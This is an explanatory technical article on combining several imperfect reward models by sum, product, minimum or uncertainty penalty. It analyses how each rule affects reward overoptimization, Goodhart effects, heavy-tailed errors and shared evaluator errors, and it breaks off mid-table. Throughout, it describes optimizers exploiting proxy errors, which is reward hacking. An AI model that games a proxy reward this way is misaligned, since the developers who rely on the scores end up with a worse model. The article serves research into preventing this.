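# Does multiplying imperfect rewards, or taking their minimum, reduce overoptimization?

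## Imperfect rewards and the ways of combining them

AI developers often improve a language model by scoring its responses and then changing the model so that its responses score higher. The true reward is what they want from the model, but nobody can compute it directly. They therefore train on proxies, which are measurable scores that stand in for the true reward, such as the share of tests a program passes or the output of a second neural network that predicts which answers people will like.

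Developers usually have more than one proxy. They may score a chat assistant on both helpfulness and harmlessness. They may also train several networks to judge helpfulness alone, hoping that their mistakes differ; such a set is called an ensemble. An optimizer needs a single number, so the developer has to choose an aggregation rule, a function that combines the scores. The usual choice is to add them. Multiplying them or taking the lowest looks safer, because an excellent score can no longer make up for a terrible one. But both rules give the most influence to the lowest score, which may also be the noisiest. The question is which effect is larger, and under what conditions.

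### Reward models and the methods that optimize them

The most common learned proxy is the reward model, typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training fits the scores to these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. The probability that annotators prefer response y₁ to y₂ on prompt x is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2.2 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 90%.

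The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n responses from a language model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. This leaves the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning trains the model, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model being trained is called the policy and is treated as a distribution over responses to each prompt.

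Either way, the distribution of responses moves away from the original, and researchers measure the distance with the KL divergence. This is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. It is zero when nothing has changed and large when the new policy often gives responses that the old one almost never gave. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

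In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, so that the policy maximizes

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting policy.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; September 2026 edition) calls this the most popular safeguard against overoptimization in current practice. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm, combines it with a limit on the size of each update. PPO also needs a second network to predict the reward, so that results can be judged by whether they are better than expected.

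Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*) and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, which determines how much training raises or lowers that response's probability. If one response in a group of four earns 1 and the other three earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful response gets an advantage of roughly +1.7 and each of the others gets roughly −0.6. *DeepSeekMath* kept a KL term with a weight of 0.04. The term is optional, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on tool use in mathematical reasoning, leaves it out.

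### The rise and fall of the true reward

If any of these methods is pushed far enough, the true reward levels off or falls while the proxy keeps rising, which is called overoptimization. The standard picture of it comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a now-historical study of GPT-3 models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements the researchers needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on such labels, optimized a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score during optimization.

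The gold score rose and then fell, under best-of-n and under PPO alike. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fit the gold reward:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on factors such as the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero gain at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form using runs with n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance and acted much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may be sensitive to their settings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to get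 the same amount of optimization, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two.

Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. In overoptimization, as Lambert explains, the policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy doesn't quite measure what we want. A typical result is long, confident answers that score well but are no more helpful than short ones.

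*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) supports the general picture and adds the role of data. It used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of preference comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold reward that best-of-n could reach with each proxy grew roughly in line with the square root of log M. The paper also derives a matching theoretical limit, in which the achievable gain with M comparisons and a KL budget of K grows like the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization does not increase the achievable gain. Returns to data are slow on this account, since the square root of log M rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 while M grows five-hundredfold. Collecting more preferences is therefore an expensive way to raise the peak, which makes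 a cheaper change, such as a different aggregation rule, worth considering.

### Five aggregation rules

The k scores for one response, s₁ to s_k, can be combined by taking their sum or product. The geometric mean is the k-th root of the product, which returns the result to the scale of the original scores. The minimum is the lowest score, and using it on an ensemble is called worst-case optimization. An uncertainty penalty subtracts a multiple of the ensemble members' disagreement, usually the standard deviation of their scores, from their mean score.

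Consider one response with scores (0.9, 0.1) and another with (0.5, 0.5).

| Rule | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | tie |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.25 | second |
| Geometric mean | 0.3 | 0.5 | second |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.5 | second |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.1 | 0.5 | second |

The last two rows agree because, with only two scores, the mean minus one standard deviation always equals the minimum. With three or more scores, the two rules can give different results.

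The sum, the product and the minimum are also related. They correspond to different values of p in the power mean, which raises each score to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. At p = 1 this is the ordinary mean, as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. For the lopsided response, these values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The product falls between the other two because it penalizes a low score heavily but still gives some credit for a higher score elsewhere.

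When every score is either 0 or 1, the product and the minimum both equal 1 if all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise, so they are the same rule, called a conjunctive reward. Developers also multiply secondary rewards, such as a bonus for brevity, by a gate, which is a factor that is 0 unless a chosen main condition holds, such as the answer being correct.

### What each ranking ignores

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the responses, so it helps to know which changes to the scores preserve that order. Adding 1 to the second score of each of the same two responses gives (0.9, 1.1) and (0.5, 1.5). The sums still tie, at 2.0, but the first response, whose original scores were lopsided, now has the higher product (0.99 against 0.75) and the higher minimum (0.9 against 0.5). Multiplying the original second scores by ten instead gives (0.9, 1) and (0.5, 5). The products, 0.9 and 2.5, keep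 their original order, but the sums no longer tie, and the minimum is again higher for the first response.

| Rule | Add a constant to one score | Multiply one score by a positive number |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | ignored | can change the ranking |
| Product, geometric mean (positive scores) | can change the ranking | ignored |
| Minimum | can change the ranking | can change the ranking |
| Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation | can change the ranking | can change the ranking |

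Welfare economists face the same problem when they combine people's utilities, because no one knows where one person's zero lies relative to another's, or how large one person's units are. Moulin reports in *Cardinal Welfarism*, a textbook chapter, that among symmetric rules that reward every improvement, only the sum ranks outcomes the same way wherever each person's zero is set, and only the product ranks them the same way whatever units each person's utility is measured in. The minimum has the strictest requirement, that all the scores share a common scale, though applying the same increasing transformation to every score doesn't change its ranking.

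### The arbitrary zero of a reward model

This is a practical problem for reward models because the Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two scores on the same prompt. Adding any amount C(x) to every score on prompt x leaves that difference unchanged, so the training data cannot determine C(x). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make the same point in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its main title with Lambert's book. They say that pairwise data identify only reward differences. Each reward model therefore has its own zero, which can differ from one prompt to the next.

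Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt does no harm when there is only one model. Best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the constant. With several models, the constant can determine which response wins. Suppose model A gives two responses the scores 2 and 1, and model B gives them 1 and 2. The models disagree by equal amounts, and the responses tie under the sum, the product and the minimum. Adding 10 to model B's scores makes them 11 and 12 and leaves every preference it predicts unchanged. But the products become 22 and 12 and the minimums 2 and 1, so the first response wins under both rules. Subtracting 3 from model B's original scores makes them −2 and −1, and the second response wins under both rules. The sums tie in every case. GRPO's normalization can't correct this because it is applied after the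 scores are combined.

When model B's scores were shifted upward, the minimum was always model A's score, so model B had no effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls the minimum and the median "meaningless" when reward models' scores are offset by different constants. The paper adds a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero, which gives all the models roughly the same zero point. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as "factual" or "toxic", do not have this problem.

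Multiplying scores also causes problems when some are negative. A response with scores of −3 and −2 has a product of 6, so it beats a response with scores of 1 and 2, whose product is 2. When only one score is negative, lowering the other raises the product. For example, (−1, 5) gives −5, while (−1, 2) gives −2. Bradley–Terry scores are often negative, so it makes little sense to multiply them raw. Shifting the scores until they are all positive avoids these problems, but the result then depends on the shift. Moulin shows this with a town that has to place a public facility along a line. Maximizing the product of the residents' utilities gives different locations under two reasonable ways of making those utilities nonnegative.

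Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, offer a more principled fix. They choose a reference response for each prompt, subtract its score from that of the response being evaluated, and apply σ. The arbitrary constant cancels, and the result is the probability that an annotator would prefer the response to the reference. These probabilities can be multiplied safely, though in practice Wang and colleagues add their logarithms, which gives the same ranking. The method still requires someone to choose the reference. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that"; for helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores among 64 sampled responses.

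They also give an example of what the transformation changes. One response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities. Another has a 45% chance on the first quality and a 99% chance on the second. The two responses' raw Bradley–Terry scores add up to the same total, but multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 for the first response and about 0.45 for the second.

The sum has the opposite weakness. It depends on scale, so a reward model whose scores are spread twice as widely as another's gets twice the weight. Gao and colleagues had to rescale their proxies for a related reason. Their gold model always labeled the higher-scoring response as the winner, even when the scores were close, which left the proxies miscalibrated.

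### One quantity or several

When two reward models score a response 0.9 and 0.1, the meaning of the gap depends on what they measure. If both measure helpfulness, at least one of them is wrong. If the first measures helpfulness and the second measures harmlessness, both may be right, in which case the response is helpful but harmful.

In the first situation there is one true value and the scores are noisy readings of it. The average is the natural estimate when errors are as likely to be high as low. But optimization favours responses with inflated scores, so disagreement between the scores is a reason to go below the average. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore build ensembles of five reward models and look for rules that return a lower score when the models disagree. The minimum and the uncertainty penalty both do this. How well either one works depends on whether the models make different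 mistakes, since a shared error, one that all the models make on the same response, produces no disagreement. A plain product fits this case badly because it lowers the score even when the models agree. If five models each score a response 0.8, the product is 0.33, while the geometric mean is still 0.8.

In the second situation, a low score carries information about the response itself. The product or the minimum may then directly express the goal, because a response that lacks one required quality has failed. In Wang and colleagues' formalization, a response counts as good only when it is good on every quality. If the judgments on the different qualities are also independent given the prompt and response, the probability that the response is good overall is the product of the separate probabilities. Without independence, the separate scores do not determine the overall probability.

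The uncertainty penalty makes little sense when the rewards measure different qualities. Scores of (0.9, 0.5) are better than (0.5, 0.5) on one quality and no worse on the other. But subtracting two standard deviations from the mean gives 0.3 for (0.9, 0.5) and 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5). The rule would train a model to do worse on the quality it is good at.

A real system can involve both situations at once, for example with five reward models for helpfulness and five more for harmlessness. The designer then chooses one rule for combining the scores within each ensemble and, separately, another for combining helpfulness with harmlessness.

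### Where the multiplicative idea comes from

The product has been used for longer to settle differences between people. In Nash bargaining, parties whose utilities can't be compared choose the option that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. Rescaling one party's utilities doesn't change which option maximizes the product, so nobody can get a larger share by claiming to care ten times as much.

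Moulin illustrates the result with a group that shares a radio with five stations. Each person likes only one station. Maximizing the sum of utilities means playing the most popular station all day. Maximizing the minimum gives every station a fifth of the time, however few fans it has. Maximizing the product gives each station time in proportion to its number of fans.

*Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022), a series of essays, places Nash bargaining in a wider family of methods that tend to maximize a geometric expectation, the multiplicative counterpart of an average. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of each possible value, averages the logarithms weighted by probability, and exponentiates the result. When the values are equally likely, this is the geometric mean. The family includes Kelly betting, a rule that sizes bets to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. Kelly betting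 never risks everything, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Garrabrant also includes Thompson sampling, which chooses between options by drawing at random from one's current beliefs, and, more tentatively, Bayesian updating.

A product suits goals with several required parts. Suppose a puzzle needs two pieces, lost in different places, and is worth nothing unless both are found. One search plan finds the first piece with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. Another finds each with probability 0.5. The sum of the probabilities is the expected number of pieces found, which is 1 under both plans. If the two searches are independent, the product is the chance of finding both pieces, which is 9% under the first plan and 25% under the second.

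This argument assumes that the scores are accurate. If the real chance was 0.4 instead of 0.1, the first plan would succeed 36% of the time, and multiplying the scores would have led us to choose the worse plan because one low score was wrong. Nash bargaining likewise assumes that utilities accurately describe what the parties want. Proxies differ from what they are meant to measure, and optimizing them tends to select the responses for which the difference is largest.

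## Mathematical analysis: what selection does to errors in the scores

Each proxy score sᵢ is the true reward V plus an error eᵢ. The distribution of the errors and the rule that combines the scores both affect how often the optimizer picks a response because errors inflated its scores rather than because its true reward is high.

Best-of-n achieves the highest average true reward that any use of the scores can produce if it ranks responses by the expected value of V given all the scores. The sum, the product and the minimum are good rules to the extent that they match this ranking.

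### Normal errors favour the mean

Suppose the true reward V and all the errors are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected value of V given k scores is then (s₁ + … + s_k)/(k + 1). This depends only on the mean score, so ranking by the mean score is ideal for every n.

The correlation with V shows how much the other rules lose. For one proxy it is 1/√2, or 0.71. Averaging k independent errors divides their variance by k, so the mean of four proxies has a correlation of 1/√1.25, or 0.89. Tumer and Ghosh show this reduction in variance for combined classifiers in *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*. The minimum of four proxies equals V plus the lowest of four errors. That lowest error averages −1.03, half the mean range of 2.058 that *Mean Width of a Regular Simplex* (2011) gives for four normal draws, but a constant shift doesn't change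 the ranking. The correlation depends on the lowest error's variance, which is about 0.49, so it is 1/√1.49, or 0.82. The variance is calculated from the density 4(1 − F(x))³f(x), a case of the general formula in Wu and Tong's *orderStatMoments* (2026).

Taking the minimum of four proxies works better than using one proxy but worse than taking their mean. In best-of-16, selecting by a perfect score would give an average true reward of 1.77, compared with 1.58 for the mean of four proxies and 1.25 for a single proxy.

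The minimum does much worse when one proxy is far noisier than the rest. Suppose three errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the fourth has a standard deviation of 5. The ideal rule weights each score by the inverse of its error variance, so the noisy proxy gets about 1% of the total weight, and the correlation is 0.87. The plain mean gives the noisy proxy 25% of the weight, and the correlation drops to 0.60. Under the minimum, the noisy proxy is the lowest score for about 43% of responses, and the correlation is only about 0.35, half that of a single good proxy. This is the clearest mathematical form of the worry that the noisiest score dominates the minimum. Dropping the noisy proxy and averaging the other three would do almost as well as the ideal rule.

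### Heavy-tailed errors can reverse the order

Normal errors are rarely extreme. If each error instead exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t of at least 1, then the minimum of two independent errors exceeds 10 with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, because both errors must exceed 10. The mean exceeds 10 whenever either error exceeds 20, which has a probability of roughly 0.005, and pairs of moderately large errors raise this to about 0.006. A combined error above 10 is therefore about 60 times as likely under the mean as under the minimum.

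Among 1,000 responses whose true rewards are normal with variance 1, on average one has a true reward above about 3. On average one also has a combined error above about 23 under the mean, or above about 5.6 under the minimum. Selecting by the mean will therefore almost certainly pick a response with a wildly inflated score. The minimum does far better, but its largest errors are still bigger than the best true rewards. The minimum of k such errors exceeds t with probability 1/t²ᵏ, which still falls more slowly than a normal tail. Adding members therefore makes large errors rarer, but with enough responses the largest errors will still exceed the best true rewards.

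These errors only inflate scores. If errors can also be hugely negative, the minimum will reject some excellent responses, because one score that is far too low is enough to make the minimum low. This usually does little harm in best-of-n, since other good responses remain in the sample, whereas a single inflated response can be the one selected. With three or more scores, the median protects against one outlier in either direction.

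Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out where best-of-n ends up as n grows. Their results concern a single score, so they apply to whatever number an aggregation rule produces. They assume that the true reward is bounded and that the error is independent of it:

- With normal errors, the average true reward of the selected response keeps rising towards its maximum.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off below the maximum.
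- With heavy-tailed errors, such as 1/t², it eventually returns to the average of an unselected response.

The last of these may appear only at large n. In simulations with Student-t errors, whose tails get lighter as the parameter ν increases, the true reward had started to fall by n = 512 for every ν from 2.5 to 6. At ν = 30 it was still rising, although in theory it must eventually fall. A curve that rises throughout a test therefore doesn't show that a larger n is safe.

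Gui and colleagues also tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all on one code-generation benchmark, the top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than the average response. With one of these models, picking the highest-scoring of the 32 responses lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points compared with picking at random.

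### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty in reinforcement learning can fail to keep the policy away from responses with extreme errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper calls a distribution heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential function of x.

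Their first theorem is that if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, another distribution exists with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting one. To construct it, they raise the total probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t, for a fixed c. Because these rewards all exceed t, the average rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is about c/t times a logarithm, and this product shrinks to zero as t grows.

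The 1/t² distribution shows how little KL divergence this takes. Rewards above 10,000 have a probability of one in 100 million, and their average is 20,000. Raising their probability to 1% adds about 200 to the average reward and takes a KL divergence of 0.13, less than the 0.19 of best-of-2. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to 1 in 10,000 also adds about 200, with a KL divergence of 0.002. If those rewards are errors, the true reward hardly changes, because at least 99% of responses are the same as before.

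Another theorem extends the result to language models, which generate a response token by token and receive a reward for the finished text. Kwa and colleagues also prove two results for light tails. If the rewards are light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in average reward. If the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty approaches zero. They find the same split between heavy and light tails when they replace the KL penalty with a cutoff and consider all responses that score above it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) likewise find in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the error determines whether optimizing a measure too hard is useless or harmful.

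The heavy-tailed theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Whether training finds them depends on the learning dynamics, and Kwa and colleagues think an optimizer with a fixed KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence.

They also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 short texts from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. So did the scores that a smaller reward model gave to random strings of tokens. Starling's scores on 30,000 random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring one they found got 2.24, against an ordinary average of 0.33, but the Llama model was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence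 of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two reward models. Both are old and small, though, and a stronger search might find worse sequences.

A different penalty can help where the KL divergence fails. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace it with the Rényi divergence, which depends on a power of the ratio between new and old probabilities and so penalizes making a very rare response common much more heavily. In the two examples above, the order-2 Rényi divergence is about 9.2 both times, while the KL divergence falls from 0.13 to 0.002. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence limits the gain in reward for a class of heavy tails somewhat lighter than 1/t². Best-of-n is also less prone to this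 failure, because it can multiply a response's probability by at most n. A response with a probability of one in 100 million cannot reach 1% unless n is at least a million.

### Errors that depend on the true reward

Gao and colleagues repeatedly observed overoptimization, which the theorems seem to rule out if real reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption fails. In their example, the true reward is normal with variance 1. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4, and all other responses are scored without error. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true reward. But a response that scores 10 almost certainly has a true reward between −1 and 1 and a large error, because true rewards near 10 almost never occur. As the cutoff score rises, the average true reward of the responses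 above it goes to 0, which is the starting policy's average.

Gui and colleagues prove a general version for bounded true rewards. If the errors are normal and their spread varies with the true reward, best-of-n converges on responses at the level of true reward where the spread is largest. If the worst responses have the noisiest scores, heavy selection does worse than choosing at random. In one of their simulations this happened even though the proxy ordered about 83% of pairs correctly, so good accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't prevent it.

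*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for when the trouble starts, for problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Suppose right answers have normal scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have a lower mean μ_w and a larger standard deviation σ_w. Wrong answers begin to produce the highest scores at about

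n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

With a lead of 1 in the mean and an excess spread of 0.3, n* is about 260. Averaging four proxies with independent errors halves both standard deviations, so the excess spread falls to 0.15 and n* rises to more than 4 billion. If the four proxies make exactly the same errors, n* stays at about 260.

The average error can also depend on the true reward. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) model the true reward and the error as jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among responses scoring above a high cutoff m, the average true reward is then about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). They assume that the true reward varies more than the error, which keeps this average positive. If the error varies more, the average can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is about −0.25m, so raising the cutoff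 by one point lowers the average true reward by about a quarter of a point, even without heavy tails. They also show that selection can drive the true reward to its minimum when errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest for bad responses. They leave the aggregation of several measures to future work.

### Products with and without an upper limit

When the scores have no upper limit, one huge factor in a product can make up for a small one. Suppose two independent factors are each at least 1, and each exceeds t with probability 1/t² for t ≥ 1. If their product is one million, the base-10 logarithm of the first factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 6. A third of the time, that logarithm is below 1 or above 5, so one factor is below 10 and the other is above 100,000. If their minimum is 1,000 instead, both factors are at least 1,000.

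The geometric mean of these two factors exceeds 10 with a probability of about 0.001, which is ten times the probability for the minimum and a sixth of the probability for the ordinary mean. So even an unbounded product protects somewhat against a single inflated score, though less than the minimum does.

When every score lies between 0 and 1, the product can't exceed the lowest score, because every other factor is at most 1. If one proxy gives a response 0.05, errors in the other proxies can't raise the product above 0.05. This is a good reason to convert scores to probabilities before multiplying them, as Wang and colleagues do. The conversion has to come before the scores are combined, because squashing a single score, or an already combined one, into this range leaves the order of the responses unchanged, so best-of-n picks the same response as before.

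Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart in reinforcement learning, since no reward is large enough to make up for its rarity. They add that bounding the reward can itself be a mistake when the true reward is unbounded. A trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

A product of bounded scores is still sensitive to noise when one of the scores is near zero. An error that raises a score from 0.02 to 0.04 doubles the product, while the same error in a score of 0.90 changes it by about 2%. The minimum also doubles if the 0.02 score is the lowest, but the sum rises by only 0.02.

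### Shared errors

The protection described so far comes from errors that differ between proxies. Split each error into a part c that all the proxies share on a given response and a part uᵢ specific to each proxy, so that sᵢ = V + c + uᵢ. Then:

- mean = V + c + mean(u)
- minimum = V + c + min(u)
- mean − λ × standard deviation = V + c + mean(u) − λ × standard deviation(u)

All three rules preserve the shared error in full. Adding the same amount to every score shifts the mean and the minimum by that amount and does not change the disagreement. The geometric mean likewise preserves an error that multiplies every proxy's score by the same factor. If all the proxies overrate a response by 20%, so does their geometric mean.

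Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the consequences for ensembles of reward models and other automated judges. Let J members each have an error variance of σ², with an average correlation of ρ between their errors. Then

- variance of the mean's error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)
- expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, once constant offsets between the members have been removed. The two quantities always add up to σ². With four members and σ² = 1, independent errors give a variance of 0.25 and a disagreement of 0.75. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 0.925 and the disagreement is only 0.075. The ensemble looks most united when averaging has helped it least.

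Correlation between the members' errors also limits how much adding members helps. The ensemble is equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members, which cannot exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, four members are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and any number of members is equivalent to fewer than 2. Correlation also makes the choice between the mean and the minimum matter less. With normal errors and variances of 1 as before, the mean of four members now has a correlation of 0.78 with the true reward, and the minimum has 0.76. Averaging an unlimited number of members would raise the correlation to only 0.82.

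Disagreement therefore detects only the errors that differ between members. Afrin and Shihab prove that no other statistic computed from the scores alone can detect the errors they share. They take any function h of the prompt and response that averages zero, add it to the true reward and subtract it from every member's error, which leaves every score unchanged. For example, four scores of 0.8 might come from a response worth 0.8 or from one worth 0.3 that all four members overrate by 0.5.

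Telling these apart requires outside evidence about the true reward, and noise in that evidence causes a further problem. If researchers measure every member's error against one stronger but imperfect judge, that judge's mistakes look like an error that all the members share. In a simulation where the true variance of the mean's error was 0.625, adding noise of variance 1 to the outside judge raised the estimate to 1.626. Using two outside judges with independent errors brought it back to 0.623. Two language models with similar training would probably not have independent errors. Pairing a program that checks answers with a separately trained judge comes closer.

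Afrin and Shihab also prove two bounds for best-of-n on the mean score. They hold only if the mean score's error has tails no heavier than a normal curve's and there are no constant offsets. If v is the variance of that error, the selected response's score exceeds its true reward by at most √(2v log n) on average, and the response falls short of the best one in the sample by at most twice that. For n = 32, the first bound is 1.3 with four independent members and 2.1 at a correlation of 0.5. Going from 32 responses to 1,024 multiplies it by only 1.4. The proof covers weighted averages of the scores, so it doesn't directly apply to the minimum.

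They simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and n with normal errors, and every average stayed within its bound. The largest observed shortfall was 12% of its bound, so that bound was very loose. They then compared aggregation rules on real models, using five reward models to score 32 answers that a small language model wrote to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The minimum and the uncertainty penalty each selected a correct answer on 10.8% of the problems, the mean on 10.0% (one problem fewer), and the best single model on 7.5%. Only 3% of the small model's answers were correct, so this test could hardly have distinguished between the rules, but it gives no sign that the minimum has a large advantage.

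### The lower-bound guarantee of the minimum

The usual argument for worst-case optimization doesn't assume any particular distribution of errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argues that using the lowest score in an ensemble helps prevent overoptimization as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. The mean lacks this protection because one member's overestimate can raise it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) builds on the same idea by taking the minimum of several models' implied rewards, after correcting for each reward's arbitrary zero point, which can vary by prompt.

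One part of the argument is certainly right. If some member scores a response at or below its true reward, the minimum does too. When this holds for every response, a policy's average true reward is at least as high as its average minimum score.

But a floor can rise while the true reward falls:

| Response | True reward | Member A | Member B | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
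| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither member overestimates either response, which more than satisfies the condition. A policy that starts with the first response and optimizes the minimum will still switch to the second. Its proxy rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while its true reward falls from 0.9 to 0.5, which is overoptimization. This happens because member B underestimates the first response, and the guarantee doesn't limit underestimates. The mean would have chosen correctly, since it gives the first response 0.6 and the second 0.5.

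The condition is also hard to meet because it has to hold for every response the optimizer might find. If four scores have independent errors that are equally likely to be high or low, all four scores are too high for one response in 16. If the errors are normal with a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the share rises to one in five. An optimizer that maximizes the minimum will favour those responses. The guarantee is most useful when avoiding a very bad outcome matters more than finding a good one and at least one member's scores are known to be conservative.

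### Uncertainty about which reward is correct

So far the proxies have been noisy measurements of one quantity. A designer may instead have several candidate rewards and not know which is right. If the probabilities assigned to the candidates are sound and the system can't learn more before acting, maximizing the probability-weighted sum of the candidates is correct, because that sum is the expected true reward.

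The result can look like overoptimization. Suppose a designer assigns reward A a 50.1% probability of being correct and reward B 49.9%, and a system must divide its time between them. If each reward grows in proportion to the time spent on it, the weighted sum is largest when the system spends all its time on A. No other division has a higher expected reward, though this one may seem reckless. If specializing earned 1 on one reward and 0 on the other, but a compromise earned 0.6 on both, the compromise would have the larger weighted sum.

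The weighted sum can go wrong if the designer gives the correct reward too low a probability or leaves it off the list, for instance by favouring simple candidates. No way of combining the listed rewards reliably fixes either error. The sum can also go wrong if one reward is much easier to increase than the others, because the system then pursues it out of proportion to its probability unless the designer first puts the rewards on comparable scales.

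The third problem is diminishing returns. People usually want some of each good thing, and a world with twice as much friendship but no fun is worse than one with both. Suppose the value of each reward grows with the logarithm of the time spent on it, and let t be the share of time spent on A. The expected value is then 0.501 log t + 0.499 log(1 − t), which is largest at t = 0.501. The best split is therefore nearly even, whereas without diminishing returns the same probabilities favored spending all the time on A.

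Maximizing this sum of logarithms is the same as maximizing t^0.501 × (1 − t)^0.499, a weighted product. So a product can be the correct rule even for a designer who only wants to maximize an expected sum, provided that the returns on each reward diminish logarithmically. If the returns diminished more slowly, the product would penalize a low score too heavily.

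## Mathematical analysis: which reward drives the training signal

Best-of-n uses the aggregation rule only to choose among finished responses. Reinforcement learning changes the model in many small steps, so the rule also determines how much each score contributes to each step. Even if a rule ranks responses sensibly, nearly all of the training signal can come from one score.

### The weight on each score's gradient

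Imagine first that the scores vary smoothly with the model's parameters. A score's gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest. By the chain rule, the gradient of the combined reward is a weighted sum of the separate gradients. The weight on score sᵢ is the rate at which the combined reward rises when only sᵢ rises:

- sum: 1
- product: the product of all the other scores
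- logarithm of the product: 1/sᵢ
- minimum: 1 for the lowest score and 0 for the rest
- sum of log-sigmoids: 1 − σ(zᵢ)

The sum of log-sigmoids is the rule that Wang and colleagues use, where zᵢ is the raw reward-model score minus the reference response's score. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are:

| Rule | Weights | Lowest score's share |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1, 1, 1 | 33% |
| Product | 0.09, 0.09, 0.81 | 82% |
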